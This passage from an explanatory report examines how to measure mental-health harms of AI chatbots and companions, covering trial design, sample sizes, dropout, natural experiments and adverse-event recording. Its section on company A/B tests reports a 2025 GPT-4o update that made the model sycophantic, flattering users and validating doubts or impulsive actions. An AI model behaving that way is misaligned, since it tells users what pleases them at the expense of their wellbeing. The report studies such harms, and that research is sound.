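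The dose in trials is also small. Five minutes a day for four weeks adds up to 140 minutes, and someone who talks to a companion for two hours a night would pass that on the second evening. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, half of whom had used it for more than a year. The 237 who shared their chat histories had exchanged about 465,000 messages in 4,664 sessions, or roughly 100 messages per session. The survey excluded casual users by requiring that people had used the product for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. Some conversations go on for days, according to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026). If harm increases with use, a low-dose trial will understate it for heavy users, and if harm begins only above some threshold, the trial may find none. The same trial could overstate the harm for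 someone who asks a chatbot one question a week.

A therapy trial normally measures its main outcome when treatment ends. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint, and that some Replika users describe guilt at "abandoning" a companion by leaving it idle. Any date for the final questionnaire is therefore arbitrary. If researchers choose one too early, they miss harm that builds up slowly and may mistake a bad first week for lasting harm.

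Researchers who recruit existing users also miss the people who have already stopped. If people tend to stop when a chatbot makes them feel worse, the remaining users will look healthier than everyone who started, which hides harm, but if people stop because they have recovered or found friends, the remaining users will look worse. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up study of 439 chatbot users, 108 had stopped by the second survey. The main results were similar with and without them. That is reassuring about people who stopped during the study, but it can't show how those who stopped before it began had fared.

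The product may also change during the trial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A year-long trial that started when the model came out would have averaged results across several versions. If one version had done harm for two months, the other ten months would have diluted the effect. A later version can be safer or more dangerous than those tested, so the trial's results could overstate or understate its risk. The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias warn, in a University of Cambridge summary of their argument, that research on products that change daily or weekly can be out of date before it is finished.

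### Who takes part, and who is watching

Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people with psychosis, social anxiety or little human company. Careful screening removes many of them from studies, though researchers have good reasons to turn away people in crisis. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots that imitate the user, excluded anyone with suicidal or homicidal thoughts, as well as people who had both severe mental health problems and great difficulty coping with them.

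Suppose 2 in 100 users are at high risk, and a chatbot raises their chance of a serious decline from 20 to 40 percent without affecting anyone else. Among 100,000 users, the chatbot would cause 400 serious declines. A trial that excluded the high-risk users would find no effect, no matter how many people took part. Excluding people with severe symptoms can also hide benefits, because they have the most room to improve.

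Consent changes how people behave as well as who takes part. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues received $100 for completing it and agreed to let researchers analyse their conversations. People may confide less in a chatbot when they know someone could read what they write, which would weaken both the comfort they get from it and any dependence on it. A study's stated purpose also shapes what people expect to feel, which can bias their answers in either direction.

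Supervision mainly makes a trial underestimate the worst outcomes of unsupervised use. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year, while clinicians reviewed the chatbot's automatic safeguards. If a clinician helps a user who has mentioned suicide, the study measures the combined effect of the chatbot and that help. Few people need such help, so it may hardly change average symptoms, but it could greatly reduce the number of suicide attempts. Regular contact with a research team may also make everyone in a trial feel somewhat better, which would lower the deterioration rate in both groups but leave the difference between them roughly correct.

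### A comparison group that goes without

Around half of American adults use chatbots, and a quarter use them almost daily, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026) by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). If researchers give one group a chatbot and leave the other alone, many people in the control group will therefore be using one too.

Any effect looks smaller when people in the control group also use chatbots. Suppose that 5 percent of people get worse without a chatbot and 6 percent with one. If half of the control group uses chatbots, 5.5 percent of the controls will get worse, and the true difference of one percentage point will appear as half a point. To detect that smaller difference, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they would need if no controls used chatbots.

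Researchers could recruit only people who have never used a chatbot, but such people are becoming scarce, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and probably differ from early adopters. Alternatively, researchers could ask controls to stop using chatbots, but the trial would then measure the effects of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effects of starting.

Even a trial with a perfect control group misses effects on other people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection about social networks, where one person's treatment changes another person's experience. Chatbot use is more private, but if a man asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing his sister as he used to, she loses the phone call too. A trial that measured his loneliness would not measure hers unless she also took part. If she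 were in the control group, her loneliness would make the two groups look more alike.

The right comparison also depends on the question. Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if the user or someone else is worse off than with no companion, or than with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a companion prevents some loneliness but discourages its user from seeing friends. The user could be no worse off than with no companion, but worse off than with one that didn't discourage seeing friends. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the comparison with no companion, while a company deciding how to design one may learn more from the comparison with a more responsible design.

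### How many people a trial would need

For two groups of equal size, statisticians estimate the number needed in each with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who get worse in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 5 to 6 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0564, or about 0.104. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.01² gives about 8,150 people needed per group.

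| Rate without a chatbot | Rate with a chatbot | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs, because the formula squares the difference. If a fifth of the participants drop out, researchers must start with about 10,200 in each group to finish with 8,150. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which takes far fewer people. A one-percentage-point rise in deterioration is still important, since it would mean 10,000 extra cases per million users.

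When an event is rare, nearly everyone in the trial contributes almost no information about it. In the last row of the table, groups of 235,000 people each would have only about 24 events without the chatbot and 47 with it. Psychotic episodes and suicide attempts brought on by a chatbot might be about that rare among ordinary users, or rarer, and no independent research team is likely to run a trial that large.

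Smaller trials often report that no serious event occurred. If each person has a probability p of an event, the probability that none of n people has one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If nobody in a group of 100 attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. With 2,000 people the limit is 0.15 percent, and researchers would need 30,000 people without an event to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

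The length of a trial matters too. Two thousand people who use a chatbot for four weeks provide about 154 person-years of use. If the risk stays constant, a trial of that size with no serious events is compatible with an annual rate of almost 2 percent, or about 0.15 percent over four weeks. At that rate, about a million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users (the number Dohnány and colleagues give) would have a serious event in four weeks. Nobody has shown that the rate is anywhere near that high, but a trial of that size with no events can't rule it out. These figures also assume that the participants resemble ordinary users and that someone would have recorded any event.

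### Why heavy users look worse

Comparing heavy chatbot users with light users instead of running a trial can mislead, because people who choose heavy use often differ beforehand. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an Aalto University study in which 18 active users of AI companions often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or a breakup. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults, found that feeling less socially connected predicted later increases in chatbot use.

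Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are isolated, and that 15 percent of the isolated users and 5 percent of the others will get worse over the next three months whether or not they use a chatbot. Suppose also that half of the isolated users and a tenth of the others become heavy users.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated people | 100 | 100 |
| Other people | 80 | 720 |
| Number who get worse | 19 | 51 |
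| Share who get worse | 10.6% | 6.2% |

In this example, heavy users get worse much more often even though the chatbot harms nobody. Researchers who measured isolation at the start could compare isolated heavy users with isolated light users, and the difference would disappear. In practice they would also have to measure grief, sleep, money troubles and anything else that leads both to heavy use and to worsening. Selection can hide harm as well. If people with many friends used a chatbot heavily for work, heavy use could look protective even if it was making them lonelier.

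### Harm that takes months

Some plausible harms come from what people stop doing. The widow who left her choir would not lose her friends in a fortnight, because they might ring her for months before giving up. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who engaged more with chatbots had lower wellbeing, partly because they saw less of others in person. The study was not an experiment, so isolation may still explain some of this link. In the deactivation trial, the gap in social contact between the two groups widened over the two weeks, and nobody knows how wide it would have become in a year.

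Delayed treatment would be even harder for a short trial to detect. For example, a man with worsening depression who would have seen a doctor in the third month might wait until the ninth because talking to a chatbot gives him some relief. A four-week trial would record only the relief, since he would have been untreated in either group. Most of the harm would occur between the third month and the ninth, when he could have been getting better. A short trial could also underestimate a chatbot's benefits, since one that persuades people to see a doctor might do most of its good after the trial has ended.

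Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short trials of social media to studying smoking for two weeks. A cigarette relieves tension in a long-term smoker, while people who have just quit are irritable and may gain weight. A two-week trial could therefore make smoking look beneficial to smokers. A short trial will likewise make a chatbot, or any other product, look better than it is if it brings quick relief and slow damage.

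### Taking the chatbot away

Deactivation trials don't require people who have never used a chatbot, and they study habits that people formed by themselves. But to infer the effect of use from the effect of stopping, researchers must assume that stopping reverses the effects of use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of people who have spent years learning a language on Duolingo. If half of them stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, and a careless researcher might conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone who neglected their friends for two years may not regain them in two weeks, so a short deactivation trial could miss lasting harm. Temporary distress at stopping could also make a chatbot look more beneficial than it is.

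In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81 percent of the 14-day group who completed the final survey had avoided AI throughout. The rest used it at some point, which probably made the measured effect smaller. The main ethical limit concerns people who rely on a chatbot to get through the night. Taking it away could be dangerous for them, but excluding them would leave out the people whose dependence most concerns researchers. Reducing their use gradually, with human support available, would be safer, but the trial would then test the reduction and the support together.

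### Encouraging some people to use it

Randomised encouragement leaves everyone free to choose whether to use the chatbot. Researchers might offer a random half of a large group a free subscription, or send them a weekly suggestion to take a break. They then divide the difference in outcomes between the two halves by the difference in use. Suppose 60 percent of people offered the subscription use the chatbot and 40 percent of the others do. If deterioration is 5.6 percent in the first group and 5.4 percent in the second, the estimated effect of use is 0.2 percentage points divided by 0.2, or one percentage point.

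The estimate applies only to people whose choice depended on the offer. It is probably a poor guide to those who would pay for a companion anyway. The key assumption is that the encouragement affects people's mental health only by changing their chatbot use. A free subscription probably satisfies this, but a message advising someone to "take a break and see a friend" does not, because they might see the friend and still keep using the chatbot.

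An encouragement trial would also need about 204,000 people per group to detect the difference of 0.2 percentage points in the example. The design is more practical for studying average loneliness than for studying deterioration. It also raises an ethical problem, because researchers would be promoting a product they suspect of doing harm. Encouraging people to use it less is easier to defend. No one seems to have published a chatbot study of this kind, although researchers have applied similar reasoning to social media, using differences in when places got internet access.

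### Releasing features to some people first

A company could give a new feature, such as memory of past conversations, to a random tenth of its users each month, and researchers could use those still waiting as the comparison group. If the order weren't random, for example if paying subscribers came first, researchers would have to assume that the groups' mental health would have changed in parallel without the feature. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin relied on this kind of assumption to study Facebook, which reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived.

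Overlapping releases can confound the comparison. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a large ChatGPT forum, found that posts about therapy and emotional attachment grew rapidly after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But OpenAI introduced memory the month before and a new voice mode in the same period, so the study makes no formal causal claim. The growth was also in what people posted about, which is weak evidence of how they felt.

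A staggered release adds little burden for users if the company was going to release the feature to everyone anyway. However, the first users take a risk they may not know about. The company should decide in advance what evidence of harm would halt the release, and check for it before the next group gets the feature.

### Adding wellbeing to company tests

AI companies already run randomised experiments called A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI ran one before an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and could validate their doubts or encourage impulsive actions. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which version people preferred, and how they used it. Users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

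Adding more users would not have fixed OpenAI's A/B test, because whether people like a reply is a poor measure of whether it is good for them. OpenAI could have sent both groups a short questionnaire on mood, sleep and time with other people, and repeated it a month later. If 5 percent of users answered, OpenAI would have needed to send it to 163,000 people in each group to get 8,150 answers, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison would depend on the people who answered being similar in the two groups. If the harmful version also made unhappy people less likely to answer, the test would understate the harm. Since an A/B test usually compares two chatbots, it would also miss any harm that both cause.

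Consent is the main ethical difficulty. Facebook was strongly criticized in 2014 after it published an experiment that had changed the emotional content of almost 700,000 users' feeds without specifically asking them. Companies routinely test changes on users, but most people would probably expect to be asked before joining a study of their mental health. Outside researchers also depend on the chatbot company for access. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists limited access to ethically obtained data among the obstacles to research on chatbots and wellbeing.

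### Model updates as natural experiments

When a company changes a chatbot for everybody at once, researchers can compare users before and after. They have to assume that nothing else affected users at the same time and that they are observing the same kinds of people in both periods.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o was close to what people fear from chatbots, and its release and removal have exact dates, but it lasted only a few days. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A depression questionnaire that asks about the past two weeks would therefore have covered at most five days of the sycophantic version. Outcomes with exact dates, such as calls to crisis lines, would suit such a short episode better, but researchers would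 need to know which callers had been using ChatGPT. No published study appears to have measured users' mental health around this update.

Researchers have studied Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 more closely. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to minors. Replika removed the feature worldwide, and companions that had been flirtatious began to change the subject. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13 percent before the change (4 of 3,072) to 0.65 percent after it (63 of 9,721).

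The daily share of negative posts on the forums rose by about 11 percentage points after the removal. It had fallen slightly around the same date in 2022, and also fell after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor updates in general easily explains the rise.

Even so, the increase from 0.13 to 0.65 percent is not a rate of deterioration. Daily posts quadrupled after the change, and many people may have come to the forum because they were upset. Users who were content, or too unwell to write, would have posted less or nothing. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their research can't establish causation. To test it differently, they randomly assigned 499 users of companion apps to imagine various updates, including one that made their companion cold. Such an experiment can show how people expect to react, which may differ from how they would feel.

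De Freitas and other researchers later compared the Replika change with the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, using 54,861 posts. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent for Replika and 15 percent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. These figures are far above 0.65 percent mainly because they count only posts that expressed such a loss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that users who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health.

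These studies mainly concern the harm of losing a chatbot, or of finding that its personality has changed. A user's grief might mean that the chatbot had been good for him, that he had become dependent on it, or both. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after complaints, which makes the effects of the switch to GPT-5 harder to analyse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) avoids much of this problem by looking only at the first 48 hours, but that is too short a period to distinguish brief distress from a lasting decline.

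In March 2023, Replika backed down and let people who had joined before February 1 restore their old companions. This allows a comparison that nobody seems to have used. People who joined in the last days of January were probably much like those who joined in the first days of February, but only the January group could restore their companions. However, neither group had much time to grow attached before the feature disappeared. Long-standing users had the most to lose, but they all joined before the cutoff, so there is no similar group to compare them with.

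Natural experiments raise fewer ethical problems than the other designs because the company makes the change and researchers only observe it. Researchers still have to take care with posts by distressed people who never agreed to be studied. Posts alone will not show how many users got worse, which requires symptom scores from before the change. Because companies often give no warning, researchers would already have to be collecting those scores from users regularly.

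## What trials leave out: adverse events, dropouts and selective reporting

A depression questionnaire doesn't record whether a chatbot user spent a night in hospital or whether her marriage ended. In a trial, researchers record these events separately, as adverse events. When they report none, they may have questioned every participant carefully or only waited for someone to complain.

### How researchers record an adverse event

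Suppose a woman in a chatbot trial takes an overdose in the third week and spends two nights in hospital. The researchers first have to find out. She might mention it at a scheduled interview, or her sister might ring them, but she might stop answering their emails. If they hear of it, they make three judgements, usually following Good Clinical Practice, an international standard written for drug trials.

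1. They decide whether the event was serious, which means that it caused death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. The overdose qualifies. A terrifying panic attack at home is severe, but it isn't serious in this sense.
2. They decide whether it was expected, by checking a list of the treatment's known harms. Drug manufacturers supply such a list, but therapy and chatbot researchers have to write their own.
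3. They decide whether it was related, meaning that the treatment may have caused it.

In drug trials, the doctor treating the participant usually judges whether an adverse event is serious and whether it is related to the drug, and the trial's sponsor judges whether it was expected. Therapy trials have no standard way of dividing these judgements. In the parenting trial by Frantz and colleagues, staff asked for details whenever a parent reported a problem and told the local lead investigator within 24 hours. The investigator decided whether the problem counted as an adverse event and whether it was serious, and judged with the staff whether the programme had caused it. They attributed no events to the programme, which may be correct, but they all worked on the trial.

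If a woman in a chatbot trial took an overdose, the investigators could at least read what the chatbot had written to her beforehand. They still wouldn't know whether she would have overdosed anyway, and most trials are too small to compare overdose rates between groups.

### What the medical definition misses

Good Clinical Practice defines an adverse event as an untoward medical occurrence. Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions*, argue that this definition misses many of the harms that psychological and lifestyle programmes can cause. In interviews they cite, some people with inflammatory bowel disease felt weaker and more anxious about the future after others tried to support them, effects that would not normally count as medical events.

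The researchers would have to record the woman's overdose, but not a separation, even if her husband had left her in the second week because of her nightly conversations with the chatbot. Dependence is even harder to record because it builds up over months, with no single date or hospital visit to report, and the user may not think anything is wrong.

The same definition includes events that have little to do with the treatment. *Efficacy and safety of behavioural activation on depression* describes a trial of a therapy that encourages depressed people to become more active. The trial's three serious adverse events were hospital admissions for a suicide attempt, a heart attack and a hernia operation, and the investigators judged none of them related to the therapy. Recording such events can reveal effects nobody foresaw, but it takes time that staff could spend asking patients about their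 marriages.

Papaioannou and colleagues propose defining harm more widely, as any event or unintended consequence that the treatment or the research could plausibly have caused and that concerns the participant or another relevant person. The separation would count, and so would dependence if it worried the user or her family. Researchers would need to note who was concerned. Someone must also find a causal link plausible before recording the event, and many researchers planning a chatbot trial a few years ago would probably not have thought of delusions as a possible harm.

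### How many therapy trials looked for harm

*Reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials of psychological interventions* (Jonsson, Alaie and colleagues, 2014) examined 132 trials published in 2010. Only 28 (21 percent) showed any sign of monitoring harm to individual patients. In four, the researchers described the adverse events and how they had collected data on them, and in another four they briefly reported that none had occurred. Fifteen covered only deterioration, and just three of those gave the number of patients who got worse, according to a 2014 summary by the National Elf Service. In one of the trials without monitoring, the researchers wrote that the treatment was "not deemed harmful".

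According to the same summary, Vaughan and colleagues compared 15 drug trials with 15 therapy trials, all chosen at random from leading journals. All the drug trials mentioned possible or actual adverse events, compared with nine of the therapy trials. A single mention anywhere in the paper was enough to count, which partly explains why the therapy figure is so much higher than Jonsson's.

Klatte and colleagues reviewed 115 protocols for psychotherapy trials, published between 2004 and 2017. Of these, 77 addressed harm in some way, but only 39 covered adverse events that were not necessarily serious. A follow-up, *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* (2023), examined the published results of 85 trials with 14,420 participants. Sixty percent of the trials reported harmful events, which could include deterioration. Researchers who publish a protocol are probably more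 careful than average, which may explain some of the apparently great improvement since 2010.

More than one in ten participants in those 85 trials had an adverse event, and more than one in 21 had a serious one. For most events it was unclear whether they were related to the treatment, so these figures are not rates of harm from therapy.

Other recent reviews give less reason to think that practice has improved. Honkalampi, Urhonen and Virtanen (2024), in *Negative effects in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapies and psychological interventions*, found that 30 percent of 1,430 publications mentioned negative outcomes, mostly people withdrawing, and that only 57 of the original studies they extracted had monitored negative effects. Among the app trials that Linardon and colleagues identified, fewer than a third reported adverse events. Miguel, Cecconi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment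 of suicidality in trials of psychological interventions for depression*, identified 469 trials, of which only 25 reported suicide-related adverse events. More than half of the 469 had excluded people at risk of suicide, so they provide little evidence about the patients for whom these events are the greatest concern.

Reporting also varies within a single kind of therapy. Only three of the 12 behavioural activation trials in the review that mentioned the hernia operation gave any data on adverse events. In *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression*, a review of a similar treatment, all but one of the studies did.

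### Why the record falls short

Psychotherapy trials often don't ask patients about adverse events. Papaioannou and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 10 percent of trial protocols left out harms on the grounds that a behavioural treatment was not expected to cause any. Some researchers rely on therapists to notice harms. *Transdiagnostic metacognitive therapy compared to disorder-specific cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders*, a recent protocol, requires therapists and other staff to report suicide attempts, self-harm and hospital admissions as soon as they discover them, but staff can't report what a patient keeps from them. *Efficacy of blended digital and face-to-face psychotherapy compared to enhanced psychotherapy* has a more demanding plan, with a checklist at sessions 1, 5, 10 and 15, at the end of treatment and at follow-up.

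How researchers look for adverse events can greatly change how many they find. In a review of meditation summarised by Papaioannou and colleagues, adverse events affected 3.7 percent of people in experiments and 33.2 percent in observational studies. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the people in the two kinds of study.

Researchers may also favour a treatment they developed. An investigator who has spent five years building a therapy may honestly conclude that a patient's divorce, rather than the therapy, caused her relapse. This bias can distort results most when someone must judge whether an adverse event is related to the treatment. A count of hospital admissions for any cause is harder to influence.

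Researchers who record harms thoroughly may still publish only some of them. Phillips, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Public perspective on potential treatment intervention harm in clinical trials*, note that journal articles often reduce adverse events to the number of people who had each one at least once, so one bad night counts the same as six weeks of insomnia. They also describe a published drug trial whose table lists only events that affected at least 10 percent of a group. In a chatbot trial with 300 people per group, that rule would leave out new sleep problems in 27 chatbot users (9 percent) and 12 controls (4 percent), even though the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

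Outsiders can detect what a trial left out only if the researchers said beforehand what they would record. Jeckel, Thiele and colleagues found in *Better safe than sorry* that preregistrations, the public plans researchers file before a trial, often lack this information or use terms inconsistently.

### When the people who get worse leave

Dropouts can hide harm even when researchers ask good questions and publish all the answers. Suppose 100 people receive a chatbot and 100 do not, and twice as many get worse in the chatbot group. Most of those who get worse with the chatbot stop answering surveys, perhaps because they blame the study or feel too low to respond. People in the comparison group leave mainly because they have lost interest.

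| | Chatbot group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| People who start | 100 | 100 |
| Get worse | 20 | 10 |
| Get worse and leave | 12 | 2 |
| Do not get worse and leave | 8 | 18 |
| Answer the final questionnaire | 80 | 80 |
| Got worse, among those who answer | 8 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

The real difference of 10 percentage points has disappeared. Comparing dropout numbers would not reveal the problem, because each group lost 20 people. The common statistical remedy, which assumes that people who left fared like similar people who stayed, would not reveal it either. If starting characteristics don't predict who worsens, this method counts two of the 20 missing people in each group as having deteriorated and again gives 10 percent for both.

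Researchers can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of deterioration. If none of the missing people got worse, the rate is 8 percent in each group, and if all of them did, it is 28 percent. The true difference could be anything from 20 points in the chatbot's favour to 20 points against it. That range is too wide to be much use, but the 160 answers don't support a narrower one.

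The better solution is to find the people who left. If researchers reached ten of the 20 who left each group, and those ten were typical, they would learn that six had got worse in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group. Applying those proportions to all 20 gives 12 and 2 people who got worse, which restores the true deterioration rates of 20 and 10 percent. The same check would correct the opposite error, which occurs when chatbot users leave because they have recovered.

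### Asking everyone the same questions

The most direct way to reduce missing reports is to ask for them. Frantz and colleagues began with an open-ended question, and only 6 percent of parents gave usable information. By the final phase they used a 12-item checklist, with an interview for anyone who reported a moderate or severe problem, and had information from every parent at each assessment. They also improved other procedures along the way, so the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone. A checklist can also miss harms its designers didn't anticipate, so Papaioannou and colleagues suggest adding an open question. Users' answers have biases too, but researchers will miss more harms if they don't ask.

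Trials need to ask the treatment and control groups the same questions about negative effects. In one trial described in *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, 39 percent of young people in the treatment group and 29 percent in the control group reported negative effects on a questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the control group is on a waiting list, researchers would have to reword the questions, since people who have had no treatment can't say whether it upset them. It's simpler to ask everyone what happened and work out the causes later.

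The groups also need equal opportunities to report harms. Someone who sees a therapist every week has many chances to mention a crisis, while someone on a waiting list may have only one. In chatbot trials, software can scan every message from the chatbot group for signs of danger, but the comparison group has no messages to scan. Researchers should leave harms found by these scans out of the comparison, or they will count more harms in the chatbot group even if the chatbot has no effect.

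Assessors who don't know which group a participant belongs to are less likely to favour the treatment. These blinded assessors can judge whether an event happened and how serious it was, but anyone judging whether the chatbot caused it has to know that the participant used one, and should preferably read the conversations. A trial could therefore have an independent panel judge causation. Participants may reveal their group in an interview, so staff would have to remove any mention of the chatbot from the notes before the blinded assessors see them.

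Three sets of guidance cover much of this. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a trial's plan should contain, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the published report. The recommendations by Papaioannou and colleagues (2024) cover how to choose which harms to record.

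| Guidance | What researchers should do | What they must decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT 2025 | Say in advance how they will define and assess harms, who will be blinded, how they will handle missing data, and what they will collect from people who stop the treatment | Which harms to look for and how often to ask |
| CONSORT 2025 | Report how they assessed harms, all harms in each group, and how many people each group lost and why | Whether to ask set questions at all |
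| 2024 recommendations | Work out likely harms from theory, past studies and the people affected; ask direct and open questions; list the anticipated harms in the plan | What is plausible, what is of concern, and which events to leave out |

SPIRIT and CONSORT are rules about what researchers disclose. Researchers who recorded harms only when participants complained can satisfy CONSORT by saying so, which still helps readers because they can then discount a report of no harms. Under SPIRIT, researchers should also say whether an independent committee will monitor the data, but they may instead explain why they don't need one.

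One of the 2024 recommendations from Papaioannou and colleagues fits chatbots badly. To save staff time, they suggest that researchers consider leaving out events that are frequent in both groups and have little evidence of a link to the treatment. Poor sleep and family quarrels are common in any group of adults. If a chatbot makes them slightly more common, researchers can detect the increase only by counting them in both groups.

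### What chatbot researchers have recorded

Few chatbot researchers have followed this advice. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 scoping review, covers 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health, found in a July 2025 search. Few monitored adverse events systematically, and most plans for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped. Some studies nevertheless documented failures, including chatbots that missed suicidal thoughts. According to *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, a companion review of what appear to be the same studies, people commonly used the chatbots less over time, which the reviewers link to distrust and limited interactivity. Researchers who did not ask about harm could not have told whether some users stopped because they felt worse.

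The company behind Woebot ran one of the more careful safety trials, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). Everyone named on the paper lists Woebot Health as their affiliation, although an outside firm recruited and randomised the participants. For two weeks in late 2023, 81 adults used a version of Woebot with generative replies and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. The trial excluded people who had a suicide plan or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

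Campellone and colleagues report no serious adverse events and no adverse events caused by the product. By the rule of three, zero serious events among 81 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7 percent over two weeks. At least eight of the 81 did not answer a question at the end of the study, and one unreported hospital stay among them would have changed the result. The trial also couldn't detect harms common to the two versions it compared.

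Software checked what participants wrote for signs that they intended to harm themselves or others. It flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people using the generative version (25 percent) and 13 of the 78 using the other version (17 percent). Campellone and colleagues consider the groups consistent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 21 percentage points. They do not say how many flags were false alarms. Flagged messages never reached the language model, so the trial provides no evidence of how the model would respond to someone in crisis.

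Staff also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, which forbade medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. One user wrote only that they were hungover, and Woebot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Staff marked the reply as undesirable but did not count it as a breach. It could have been worse for someone trying to stop drinking than a mild breach of the rules.

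*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot by Spring Health, the company developing the chatbot. 125 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety used the chatbot for two weeks, with no comparison group. The researchers excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, a serious mental illness or a current therapist. Software monitored the conversations and alerted clinicians, who read each flagged transcript within two hours.

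Ten people (8 percent) triggered an alert. Five alerts concerned harm to the user, two concerned harm to others and three concerned harm from others. The clinicians decided that none required a phone call. In the five alerts about harm to the user, users had mentioned risk factors, such as feeling like a burden, or had mentioned death in other contexts, but they had not mentioned suicidal thoughts.

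The 8 percent is therefore not a rate of adverse events. The company had deliberately made the software oversensitive, and a less sensitive version might have flagged two people or none. The clinicians reviewed only flagged transcripts, so any cases the software missed went uncounted. A user who stopped sleeping or quarrelled with her husband would also go uncounted unless she wrote about it in words the software flagged as dangerous.

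Ninety-five percent of participants stayed to the end, so the results can't have lost much to dropout. But participants received $50 for each week they used the chatbot for an hour, which gave them a reason to continue even if they disliked it.

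## Asking people what went wrong: questionnaires and surveys

A chatbot user who has stopped sleeping may never write anything that safety software flags, but she can tell researchers about it if they ask. Therapy researchers have written several questionnaires that cover such problems, including ones a depression scale mostly misses, such as shame about being in treatment. Some also include questions about whether the therapy caused the problems. Most people can say whether they slept badly last month, but it is much harder for them to judge whether they would have slept better without the therapy or the chatbot.

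### How the Negative Effects Questionnaire works

In *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016) describe how they built the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ). They drew 60 possible items from a consensus statement by researchers, a trial that had asked people with social anxiety about unwanted events, patients' own accounts from four trials, and the published literature. Five people who knew nothing about the subject then read the items aloud and said what came to mind, which helped the researchers find confusing wording.

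Each item describes an event, such as "I had more problems with my sleep", and has three questions:

1. Did you experience this? (Yes or no.)
2. If so, how negatively did it affect you? (From 0, not at all, to 4, extremely.)
3. What probably caused it, the treatment or other circumstances?

The answers to the first question record adverse events. The third question asks the patient to judge whether an event was an adverse reaction, a judgement that investigators make in most trials.

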